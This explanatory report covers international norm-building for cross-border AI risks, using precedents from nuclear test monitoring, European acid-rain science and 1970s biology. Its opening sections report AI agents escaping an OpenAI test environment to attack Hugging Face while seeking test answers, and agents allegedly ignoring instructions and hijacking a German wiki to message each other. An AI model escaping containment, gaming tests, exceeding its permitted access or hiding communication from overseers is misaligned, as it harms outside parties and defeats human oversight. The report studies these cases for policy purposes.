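# How scientists build international norms for cross-border AI risks before treaties exist

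## What does it mean for scientists to build norms before a treaty?

A transboundary AI risk is one that can harm people outside the country where a developer builds, trains or runs the system. No treaty yet governs how countries should handle such risks, but researchers from several countries have begun agreeing on what AI developers should never do, assessing the evidence together, exchanging test results, and working out how outsiders could monitor AI development. Scientists did comparable work on nuclear tests, air pollution and genetic engineering, sometimes years ahead of governments and not always successfully.

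### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (programs in which a model plans and carries out long series of actions by itself) broke out of a test environment at the American company OpenAI. They attacked Hugging Face, a New York company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for users worldwide. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure how well its models could hack, and the agents were looking for the answers to the test. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July.

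Hugging Face, the victim, went public first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with the public models that its users download, and it had informed law enforcement. It did not know whose model had attacked it. Five days later OpenAI (2026) named its own models as the source, and later that month it added that they had also entered four accounts on four other, unnamed services. Forlini reported that a customer of the computing company Modal Labs was also affected.

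The case crossed borders even though both companies are American, because Hugging Face's users live all over the world and the case came under European law. The European Commission asked whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU. It asked the same question of Anthropic, another American developer, whose model had attacked three outside organisations during testing. A clearer example of cross-border harm came in May, two months before the July attack. Thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the site was a dormant wiki, which the agents used to send messages to one another.

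It is hard to say which rules applied to the July attack. California, New York and Illinois all require developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyze the definition, which all three laws share, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of its four categories require actual harm, at minimum bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to subvert the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that the July attack met all these conditions. Even when a report is mandatory, the laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

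The EU's AI Act goes further and also covers foreign companies that sell AI in the EU (Euronews, 2026). Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for such models (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face attack was reportable, and OpenAI did tell the AI Office about it. They are less confident about future incidents. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) had already pointed out that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves many terms vague or undefined.

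The duties had applied since 2025, but, as Tech Policy Press explained, the Commission could investigate and fine only from 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack ended. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed reporting that in October the AI Office judged the documents both companies had volunteered to be insufficient and sent formal requests. Some lawyers answered that the Act exempts research and therefore testing. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still reading the replies while it prepared formal investigations. Nearly five months after the attack, the reach of the one law with real penalties was still unsettled.

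By July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). A report to one government also doesn't automatically reach another. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with a country outside the EU only after the two sides have made a confidentiality agreement.

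### Four kinds of transboundary risk

Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the case belongs with accidents and loss of control. In these cases, harm occurs wherever the system happens to reach, and may affect people who have never dealt with the developer.

Misuse differs from an accident because someone intends the harm. A person in one country can use a model from a second country to attack a third. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) gives misuse as its example of a cross-border risk that national rules cannot handle alone. To the victim, misuse and an accident may look identical. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it still assumed that an attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or run an open-weight model without restrictions.

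Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its maker cannot take it back. Hugging Face's defence depended on such a model. The commercial models it tried first refused to process real attack data, so its staff ran GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own servers. This kept the stolen credentials in-house. It also meant that neither Z.ai nor any government could have switched the model off, and they would be equally unable to do so if someone ran it with worse intentions.

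Competitive pressure on safety is less direct. A company or country that spends time on precautions may fear that a rival will use that time to get ahead. After the July attack, OpenAI tightened the controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity". A competitor abroad that skips the same controls avoids that slowdown, but if its model escapes, people in another country may be harmed.

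The four are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may not help with another. Incident reports help developers learn from accidents, but developers cannot recall a dangerous open-weight model after its release, even if someone reports it.

### Why treaties come late

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. The closest equivalent for AI is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It largely excludes research on systems not yet in use, so it probably would not have applied to the July attack.

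Uncertainty is part of the difficulty. Governments hesitate to bind themselves against a danger whose size experts dispute, and a treaty written for today's AI systems may suit the next generation poorly. Governments also define safety differently. Chatham House contrasts China, which defines AI risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security, with Canada, the United States, Britain and the EU, whose approaches start from rights and democratic values but differ on how to grade risks. But uncertainty can sometimes help states agree. The political scientist Oran Young argued in 1989 that states bargain more readily over fair rules when they cannot tell who will gain from them. His argument applies less where governments already believe they know who is ahead.

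Rivalry makes it even harder to agree on global rules. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes powerful incentives against such rules, because major powers and leading companies are competing for AI's rewards. Rivalry also affects allies. When the EU's enforcement powers took effect, Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews that Washington might treat their use as an attack on American commercial interests.

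Making a treaty is also slow. States must negotiate a text, sign it, and ratify it, often through a vote in parliament, and the treaty enters into force only when enough of them have ratified it. Negotiators began work on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1973 and opened it for signature in 1982, and it took effect in 1994. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, formal conventions will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term, and progress will probably start with non-binding agreements and norms.

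### Norms, soft law and the three tracks

A norm is a shared expectation about how a group of actors ought to behave, whether or not any law states it. Soft law is a set of written, non-binding rules, such as a declaration, a code of conduct or a list of principles. Norms and soft law often occur together, but not always. Security researchers expect anyone who finds a flaw in software to tell the maker before making it public. OpenAI did so with the flaws its models had found, though no treaty required it to. A text can also exist while the expectation stays weak. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, but the United States, which rejoined the organisation in 2023, had still not adopted it when the Carnegie Endowment published its paper in 2024.

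Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks involve only officials, as when American and Chinese officials met about AI in 2024. Track 2 talks involve only outside experts. Western and Chinese AI scientists held such talks in Beijing in March 2024 to discuss red lines, meaning capabilities, behaviours or uses of AI that nobody should ever allow. Track 1.5 talks involve both groups, and the officials usually speak for themselves rather than for their governments.

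Track 2 is attractive because a scientist can suggest an idea or admit a doubt without committing a government to anything, but the result has no official force. Chatham House cautions that such exchanges matter for policy only if somebody brings their findings into policymaking.

In this report, a collaboration is "scientist-led" if it crosses borders and the researchers set its agenda and control its content. The definition doesn't depend on who funds or hosts the work, because nearly all of it receives some government or company money.

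### Three jobs for scientists

Before a treaty exists, scientists can share data, set norms or build monitoring. These jobs make different demands.

Data can be shared as long as whoever holds it is willing. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events and published a technical timeline with contributions from OpenAI. Outsiders could then compare the victim's account with the developer's. Forlini observed that OpenAI's much shorter update included a detail missing from Hugging Face's report, which is a fair argument for having both.

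Setting a norm requires agreement, often among competitors. Arnold and Llerena ask how quickly OpenAI alerted the affected parties after it discovered the incident. If the answer were three days, nobody could say whether that was prompt or negligent without a shared expectation of how long a developer may take.

Monitoring is the regular collection of data about an activity, whether or not any rule governs it, and it needs lasting access. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess its models' behaviour during the attack and publish what they found. That is useful, but it was a single inquiry at the company's invitation, and monitoring would have to continue even when nothing seems to have gone wrong. Verification, by contrast, means checking whether a specific claim or commitment is true, with evidence that the other side can accept.

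A treaty adds a legal obligation to all this. It does not by itself produce the data, the instruments, or the agreement on what counts as good conduct, so scientists who supply them early are doing work that a later treaty would need. Political scientists have two well-known theories about whether governments then use this work.

### Epistemic communities and the Mediterranean

Peter Haas developed his theory in a 1989 article on pollution in the Mediterranean and set it out in general form in 1992. An epistemic community, in his sense, is a network of experts who share beliefs about a problem's causes and about what should be done, and whom governments consult. Its members also share values and standards for judging evidence. This separates them from a lobby, which may want a policy without caring much whether the evidence supports it, and from a profession, whose members may share methods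 but no policy aim. The theory runs as follows:

1. Governments face a problem whose causes and consequences they cannot judge for themselves.
2. Officials ask experts for advice.
3. Because the experts agree among themselves, different governments hear much the same account of the problem.
4. Some of the experts take posts in ministries and international bodies, where they draft policies and stay on after the first alarm has passed.
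5. Governments come to see their own interests differently, and their policies converge.

The Mediterranean was an unpromising place for scientists to build norms. Its coastal states included rivals such as Israel and its Arab neighbours, and Greece and Turkey. Algeria suspected that environmental rules would hold back its industry, and most governments worried mainly about oil from ships. They nevertheless adopted a joint action plan under the United Nations Environment Programme in 1975, and about eighty marine laboratories around the sea began to measure pollution with common methods. The UN programme gave the poorer laboratories equipment and training. The scientists drew attention to pollution from cities, factories, farms and rivers, which most governments had neglected and which would cost far more to control than oil from ships.

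The treaties followed in stages, beginning in 1976 with the Barcelona Convention, a general framework, and protocols on dumping and oil emergencies. A protocol on pollution from land followed in 1980. Haas found that governments supported the plan most strongly where members of the scientific network had gained influence inside the administration. Algeria, initially reluctant, came to support it. He took this pattern as evidence against the simpler explanation that France, the strongest country in the region, had dictated the terms.

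The first treaty came only a year after the laboratories began their joint work, so the case shows scientists strengthening an agreement better than it shows them working long without one. An agreement also does not guarantee cleaner water, and Jon Birger Skjærseth, who studied the same plan in the 1990s, was much less impressed by its practical effect.

Haas's theory predicts that experts have the most influence when officials are uncertain, experts agree with each other, and some of those experts work inside government. If the experts disagree publicly, the third step fails, and so do the rest.

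### The norm life cycle

In a 1998 article on international norms, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how an expectation spreads in three stages from a few believers to most of the world.

In the first stage, emergence, people they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that some familiar practice is unacceptable. These entrepreneurs usually need an organisation to work from. One of their examples is Henry Dunant, the Swiss businessman whose campaign for wounded soldiers led to the Red Cross. Persuasion is slow, and many proposed norms never get past this stage.

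If enough states accept the norm, it reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins. Finnemore and Sikkink put the threshold at roughly a third of all states, but they add that some states matter more than others. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. During the cascade, governments join partly because others have joined, since they want to look legitimate and dislike being the exception. The campaign against landmines fits this pattern, with about sixty states backing a ban by mid-1997 and some 120 signing the treaty that December.

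In the last stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm. Laws and official procedures include it, and professionals learn it in training, so newcomers follow it out of habit. For example, few people today debate whether women should vote, which was once a radical demand.

The theory predicts a long period of little visible progress, then rapid change if the tipping point comes at all. For frontier AI, whether critical states adopt a norm probably matters more than how many states do. A red line endorsed by a hundred governments without a frontier developer would achieve little if the United States and China stayed out.

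The two theories therefore require different evidence. To apply Haas's, one would ask how many AI scientists advise ministries or work in AI safety institutes (public bodies that test advanced systems), and whether they agree with each other. To apply Finnemore and Sikkink's, one would count the governments that have accepted a norm and identify those that have not.

### Do governments pick the experts who suit them?

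Haas's chain begins when officials look for advice, and they choose whom to ask. A government that has already decided on a policy can appoint experts who share its view and then present the policy as science. Chatham House favours scientist-led exchange but warns that policymakers can co-opt, reframe or even blame supposedly independent experts, and that some scientists have their own political biases.

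Appointment rules can partly limit this. For the scientific panel that advises on the AI Act, the European Commission allows at most three nationals of any one country and appoints members in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months. That makes it hard for one country to pack the panel, although the Commission still chooses the members.

The Mediterranean case partly answers this objection. If governments only picked experts who agreed with them, Algeria should have kept its original position, but it changed it. A sceptic can answer that the equipment and training also made membership attractive, and Haas's evidence does not fully separate the two influences. His theory suggests that the objection should be strongest when experts disagree. When they largely agree, a government looking for a friendly opinion has to rely on someone most of the field rejects, and its rivals will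 notice. AI researchers still disagree about how likely the gravest risks are and how soon they might arrive, so a minister who wants either alarm or reassurance can find a well-qualified scientist to provide it.

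## How did scientists monitor nuclear tests and air pollution before the treaties?

Governments could pick convenient science in the 1950s too. On 19 September 1957 the United States set off Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton explosion (equal to 1,700 tons of TNT) under the Nevada desert. It was the first underground nuclear test to fully contain its radioactive products. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, announced that seismometers had detected Rainier no more than 400 kilometres away. If so, nobody abroad could have detected a similar test deep inside the Soviet Union. Seismologists protested, and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording from Alaska. In *The GSE Story*, Console (2025) also doubts the second figure because the Alaskan instrument recorded many signals of similar size within the same 24 hours.

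### A plan for 170 control posts

In July 1958 scientists from four Western and four Eastern bloc countries met in Geneva to work out whether governments could detect violations of a test ban. This Conference of Experts soon agreed about most kinds of test. Explosions in the air or on the ground give off sound waves, radio waves and radioactive debris, and explosions at sea send sound through the water. Outsiders can detect a deep underground test only by its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

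The British delegation proposed a network of 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with about ten seismometers. Between 100 and 110 would stand on continents and the rest on islands. The experts expected this network to identify 90% of earthquakes at least as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest. Soviet scientists expected about 20 such cases a year and the Americans about 100.

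The agreement soon broke down. Later in 1958 American scientists analysed new underground tests and concluded that explosions produced weaker signals than the conference had assumed, so more earthquakes would look like tests. Soviet delegates refused to reopen the question. In 1959 American physicists added that a country could muffle a test by setting it off inside a large cavity. By early 1963 the two sides were arguing over how many inspections to allow on Soviet soil each year, with the United States wanting seven and the Soviet Union offering three. That August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. Nobody built the control posts, although Console reports that, judging by later networks, they would have detected events down to about magnitude 3.

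### A standing group with no treaty to serve

In 1969 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published a study by specialists from ten countries, four of them nuclear powers, who thought that 50 to 100 good seismic stations could monitor underground tests worldwide. Experts also met from time to time at the disarmament conference in Geneva. After one meeting, in July 1973, two young researchers from the Swedish defence research institute, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional meetings would never lead to anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments.

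Sweden took up the idea, and on 22 July 1976 the conference set up what became known as the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE). No test ban was under negotiation at the time. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened talks on one in 1977 and abandoned them in 1980, but the GSE kept meeting until 1996.

The conference asked the group to "specify the characteristics of an international monitoring system". Dahlman (2013) recalls in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear* that governments restricted the group to seismology for political reasons. Its members could not negotiate a treaty. By March 1978 they had agreed on a basic design with more than fifty stations around the world, a system for exchanging their data, and international centres to process it.

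The GSE is a borderline case of scientist-led work. Governments appointed its members and approved its mandate, and the group adopted its main reports by consensus, so one delegation could delay them. But the members ran the group themselves. They had only two chairmen in twenty years, Ulf Ericsson and then Dahlman, although international bodies normally rotate the post. They met in Geneva for four weeks a year, while hundreds of people in their home countries built stations and tested equipment.

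*Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), by VERTIC, a London organisation that studies how to check compliance with treaties, describes the group's research agenda as unconnected to political negotiations. But according to Conference on Disarmament (1986), some delegations considered the work "organically linked" with progress on a treaty, while others thought such matters were outside a technical group's responsibilities.

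### How the stations exchanged readings

The group distinguished two levels of data. Level I was a short list of measurements for each signal, such as its arrival time, frequency and amplitude. Level II was mainly the full recorded waveform, which was far larger and which countries would request only for events of particular interest. In the first trial the exchange worked like this:

1. An analyst at each station read the day's recordings and extracted the Level I measurements.
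2. A national centre coded them into a message and sent it over the telecommunications network that weather services use.
3. International data centres matched the signals from different stations. Because scientists know roughly how fast seismic waves travel, the differences in arrival time show where and when an event happened.
4. The centres sent every participant a preliminary list of events after about a week and a final bulletin after about two.

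Romney, Campanella and colleagues (1986), staff of the American centre, explain in *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment* that every participant would have access to all the data and draw its own conclusions. Nobody at an international centre therefore had to accuse a country of testing. This made it easier for rivals to join, but left this step, the most contentious one, to each government.

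### Three trials and their faults

After smaller exchanges in 1980 and 1981, the GSE ran three large trials, mostly using natural earthquakes.

| Trial | Dates | Countries | Stations | International centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 October–14 December 1984 | 37 | 75 | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington |
| Second | 22 April–9 June 1991 | 34 | 60 | The same three and Canberra |
| Third | 1 January 1995–early 2000 | 60 | 43 primary, 90 auxiliary | Arlington, near Washington |

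The first trial largely tested whether data messages would arrive. The Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986) reports that 74% reached the international centres at the first attempt, and 83% after the centres requested the missing ones again. The rate was 96% for Europe and 40% for Peru. Poor organisation was probably a bigger cause than faulty equipment, as participants used the wrong message headers or announced too late that they were joining. Many operators still typed messages by hand or fed in punched tape. The expert group had allowed two weeks for setting up communications and afterwards recommended at least six.

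The analysts also received more data than they could easily handle. Some stations reported hundreds of quarry blasts, and the one at Scott Base in Antarctica recorded 1,044 eruptions of Mount Erebus. Only 15 of the 75 stations attempted the fuller set of measurements.

By 1991 the group could exchange waveforms on a large scale over satellite and cable links between the centres, but new problems appeared in the analysis. Preliminary results in Conference on Disarmament (1991) show that about 20% of the signal reports arrived after the deadline and more than half of all reported signals could not be matched to any event. About half the stations were in or around Europe, where they picked up many quarry blasts, while Africa and South America had few stations. Only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins appeared in all four centres' reports, although the system was meant to give every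 government the same account. Fifteen years after its creation, the group had still not studied how to use its data to tell explosions from earthquakes.

The GSE responded by replacing the four centres with one. It also divided the stations into about 50 primary ones, which would send data continuously, and at least 100 auxiliary ones, which would send data on request. It tested this system from 1995. *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), by NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that operates a large seismic array, reports that one centre could handle the expected volume of data, but that recruiting countries had been harder and much slower than planned. Some countries needed money, equipment or training from others before they could join. The network also needed more calibration before it could locate events to within 1,000 square kilometres on every continent, and the GSE still wanted better protection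 against tampering and equipment failure.

### The same magnitude, different yields

Detecting a test and estimating its size are separate problems. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Ten years later the Reagan administration reported that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation". The accuracy of that claim depended on the geology of the test site in Kazakhstan, because the rock around an explosion affects the seismic signal used to estimate its size.

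Seismologists estimate the yield of an explosion from its magnitude with the relation

m = a + b log Y

where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. The constants a and b depend on the test site. For Nevada, the seismologist John Murphy published a = 3.92 and b = 0.81. For the main Soviet site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, Frode Ringdal, Peter Marshall and Ralph Alewine published a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 in 1992.

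Suppose that instruments abroad record a Soviet test of magnitude 6.0. With the Nevada constants:

log Y = (6.0 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.57, so Y ≈ 370 kilotons

With the Semipalatinsk constants:

log Y = (6.0 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.07, so Y ≈ 117 kilotons

The first answer is more than twice the legal limit, and the second is well below it. The rock beneath Nevada is hotter and absorbs more of the energy of seismic waves than the old, cold rock beneath Kazakhstan. A Soviet test therefore looked larger from far away than an American test of the same yield.

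American officials knew this and corrected for it, but many academic seismologists disagreed with them about the size of the correction. Additional recordings from far away could not easily settle the disagreement. Scientists needed either the true yields of past Soviet tests, which were secret, or measurements of the ground near the test site.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismic stations near the two countries' nuclear test sites. Scientists from both blocs had discussed sealed, unmanned stations at the Pugwash conferences, a series of private meetings, since the early 1960s, but this time they got their equipment into the Soviet Union. Within weeks, a team led by seismologists from the University of California, San Diego,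 was recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, and two more stations there followed. The partners also set up stations around the Nevada test site.

Only the American side of the agreement was private. Evgeny Velikhov, who negotiated for the Academy, advised the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration opposed a test ban and gave the project little help.

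When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it required the Americans to switch off their instruments during the explosions, so the stations could not catch a violation. They could still measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves, using earthquakes and, in September 1987, chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons that the partners set off for the purpose. The results supported the seismologists who had argued for a larger correction. They also showed that the region was quiet enough for nearby instruments to detect very small explosions.

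In August and September 1988, the two governments each sent a team to the other's test site to measure the yield of one explosion directly. In 1990 they agreed on new rules for checking the 150-kiloton limit, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed. The private project was only one cause of this progress, but it had already shown that Soviet authorities would accept American instruments and scientists close to a secret site.

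### What the test-ban treaty took over

*Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) recounts how governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996. The treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature on 24 September 1996. It provides for a secretariat that sets up the International Monitoring System and helps countries establish their stations (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty (CTBT)*, 2026).

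The seismic part of that system follows the GSE's two-tier design. It has 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations, and a single international centre, now in Vienna, processes the data. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996), 32 of those primary stations and 38 of the auxiliary ones were already working in the group's third trial. The auxiliary figure was low partly because the trial used whatever stations were available, and too many of these were in Europe, North America and Australia.

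The experimental centre in Arlington kept running until early 2000 while the centre in Vienna started up, and handed over its software in stages until 2002. Many GSE members took jobs at the new organisation or represented their countries there, much as Haas's theory would predict.

The treaty also provides for three networks outside the GSE's original remit, which detect sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive material in the air. The designers modelled them on the seismic network, but none had been through comparable international trials. Fixing the stations in a treaty also has a drawback. Dahlman points out that civilian scientists have since built many seismic stations of the same quality, and that these and the official stations together monitor an area far better than the official ones alone.

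### Who sent the sulphur?

Scientists could easily measure the harm from air pollution, but its origin was disputed. Power stations and factories that burn coal and oil release sulphur dioxide, which can travel for days before reaching the ground in rain or as gas and particles. In 1967 Svante Odén, a Swedish soil scientist, argued that sulphur from Britain and central Europe was acidifying Scandinavian lakes and soils. Sweden presented the case at the 1972 UN environment conference in Stockholm, but Britain and West Germany, two of the largest emitters, were unconvinced.

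That year eleven Western European countries began a joint study under the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), coordinated by the Norwegian Institute for Air Research. Scientists sampled air and rain at ground stations and took more samples from aircraft. They estimated where the sulphur came from and used weather records to calculate where it went. In 1977 they reported that emissions from other countries measurably affected the air in every participating country. In five of the eleven, more than half of the deposited sulphur came from abroad. The calculations were rough, and Eastern Europe did not take part. Norway and Sweden could not get a full account of their pollution without Poland, East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

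The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe had members from both blocs. Under its auspices, a wider monitoring programme began in 1977, known as EMEP (from the European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme). Its scientists worked as follows:

1. Stations far from local chimneys took daily samples of air and rain by common methods. The Norwegian institute sent identical test samples to the national laboratories, so that a difference between two countries reflected their air and not their chemists.
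2. Governments compiled emission inventories. For sulphur, an inventory starts from the amount of each fuel burned and its sulphur content, less whatever the plant retains or removes. The modellers assigned the totals to squares measuring 150 kilometres on each side.
3. Meteorological centres in Oslo and Moscow used wind data to trace parcels of air back over four days. A model added sulphur as each parcel crossed an emitting square and removed it as rain or contact with the ground took it out.
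4. The scientists compared the calculated concentrations with the measured ones.
5. They added up the deposits by country of origin.

The result is a matrix with the emitting countries along one side and the receiving countries along the other. The amount that falls on country j is

D(j) = B(j) + the sum over all countries i of T(i,j) × E(i)

where E(i) is what country i emits, T(i,j) is the share of it that lands on j, and B(j) is sulphur that the model cannot assign to any country.

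Suppose, using invented figures, that country A emits 1,000 units of sulphur and 5% of it lands on its neighbour B. B then receives 100 units in total: 50 from A, 20 from its own chimneys and 30 from elsewhere. A 30% cut in A's emissions would reduce B's total by 15 units, while the same percentage cut in B's own emissions would reduce it by only 6. Norway was in roughly B's position, as about nine-tenths of the sulphur that fell on it came from abroad, whereas most of the sulphur that fell on Britain was British.

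The matrix's accuracy depended on emissions inventories that governments compiled themselves. The Soviet Union would not reveal where its emissions came from and instead offered figures for the sulphur crossing its western border. The scientists accepted these figures because imprecise Soviet data made for a better map of European pollution than no Soviet data.

### From a convention without numbers to sulphur limits

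In November 1979, 32 countries from both blocs signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in Geneva. They promised to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and gradually reduce it "as far as possible", but set no figure or deadline. They specified in a footnote that the convention contained no rule on liability for damage. They made more definite commitments on science, agreeing to continue EMEP and to exchange data on emissions or, to suit the Soviet Union, on pollution flows across borders. The convention came into force in 1983.

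EMEP, the European air pollution monitoring programme, at first relied on money from the UN Environment Programme and voluntary contributions. In September 1984, governments signed the first protocol to the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, which required its parties to pay a yearly share of EMEP's costs. They made this commitment before any binding commitment to cut pollution.

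Limits followed in July 1985, when 21 countries agreed in the Helsinki Protocol to cut their sulphur emissions, or the flows across their borders, by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. Britain, Poland and the United States did not join. Together, the parties cut their emissions by more than half by the deadline. The 30% figure had little to do with the matrix. It was a round number that enough governments could accept, and it applied equally to countries whose sulphur did very different amounts of damage.

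The second sulphur protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994, followed the science much more closely. Ecologists had mapped critical loads, the amount of acid that soils and lakes in each area can absorb without long-term harm. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, founded near Vienna by countries from both blocs, combined these maps with EMEP's matrix and cleanup costs. Its computer model could then search for the cheapest set of national cuts that would bring deposits closer to the critical loads. The resulting limits varied widely. Germany accepted a cut of 83% from 1980 levels by 2000. Britain, which had refused a 30% cut nine years earlier, accepted 50% by 2000 and 80% by 2010. Governments still bargained over the model's results, which led, for example, to Britain's late final deadline.

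### Did the science bring about the treaties?

In both cases, scientists needed more than data to persuade governments. The air pollution convention owed much to détente. After the Helsinki summit on European security in 1975, the Soviet leadership wanted another East–West agreement, and the environment was a safer subject than arms or human rights. The Scandinavians had already measured a problem and had a working programme, without which the two blocs might have chosen a different subject. If there had been no détente, the Scandinavians might have been left with a Western study that had no Eastern data.

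It is also unclear how much the treaty contributed to these reductions. West Germany resisted sulphur limits until 1982, when it changed its position largely because Germans believed that acid rain was killing their own forests. France was replacing coal and oil with nuclear power for other reasons. In 2005, Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova tested the Helsinki Protocol statistically and found that countries that ratified it cut their emissions substantially. But after accounting for countries already inclined to cut being more likely to join, they could detect no effect of the protocol itself. That result concerns the protocol's flat 30% target. The 1994 limits are better evidence of scientific influence, because nobody could have calculated such different cuts for different countries without the matrix and the critical loads.

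In the nuclear case, the GSE did not decide when negotiations would start. Its basic design was already sixteen years old when they began. By then the Cold War had ended, and Russia and the United States had both stopped testing. VERTIC credits the group with keeping the idea of a test ban alive, which is plausible but difficult to test. It also calls the group the only continuing multilateral dialogue on disarmament during the Cold War. That goes too far, since the same conference spent the 1980s negotiating a ban on chemical weapons.

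It is easier to show that the group affected the treaty's contents and how quickly governments could carry it out. In 1958 the experts had a plan on paper, and the next set of measurements undermined it. In 1996 the negotiators had a network that had run for over a year and a list of its known faults. Dahlman concludes that scientists can usefully prepare verification before negotiations begin, without replacing the negotiations or committing anyone to start them. The scientists monitoring tests had an advantage that people trying to verify claims about AI may lack, because an explosion shakes the ground whether or not the tester cooperates.

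Better detection did not remove the political objections either. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo, a comparison with American and Soviet test records after the Cold War showed that NORSAR's instruments had registered all the tests. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Some opponents argued that very small or muffled tests could escape detection, and others argued that the United States might need to test its ageing warheads.

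The treaty is still not in force because 44 named states must all ratify it first. As Congressional Research Service (2014) explains, the 163 ratifications it had by September 2014 were therefore not enough. Global Issues' *Call for Global Ban on Nuclear Weapons Testing* (2015) lists the eight then missing: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States, which had signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan, which had not signed. Russia became the ninth when it revoked its ratification in November 2023, as CTBTO's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms. By requiring all 44 to ratify, the negotiators in effect treated them as critical states, in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, and gave each a veto.

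The monitoring system already operates, although the treaty is not yet in force. More than 90% of its 337 planned facilities are working and sending data to Vienna, according to the Japan Geoscience Union (JpGU). The organisation that runs it is still officially a preparatory commission with a provisional secretariat, and had 340 staff from 92 countries in July 2025 (CTBTO, 2025). Its stations detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. However, governments can demand an on-site inspection under the treaty only once it is in force, so nobody yet has a legal right to inspect the site of a suspicious event in a country that denies testing.

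## When have biologists' voluntary rules held, and when have they failed?

A biologist can do a dangerous experiment in an ordinary laboratory without anyone outside noticing, whereas seismologists can detect a nuclear test from another continent. Biologists who wanted to stop their colleagues from doing such experiments have therefore relied on persuasion and on whoever controlled funding, materials and publication.

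### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. His graduate student Janet Mertz mentioned the plan at a summer course on Long Island. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people and telephoned Berg to object. Berg dismissed the worry at first but gave up the experiment a few months later, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025).

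Two years later such experiments became much easier. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), joined DNA from different organisms and copied the result, known as recombinant DNA, in bacteria. With Berg's student John Morrow, they then did the same with frog DNA. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, argues that the frog experiment heightened both the fear that genes would escape and the hope that bacteria could make drugs.

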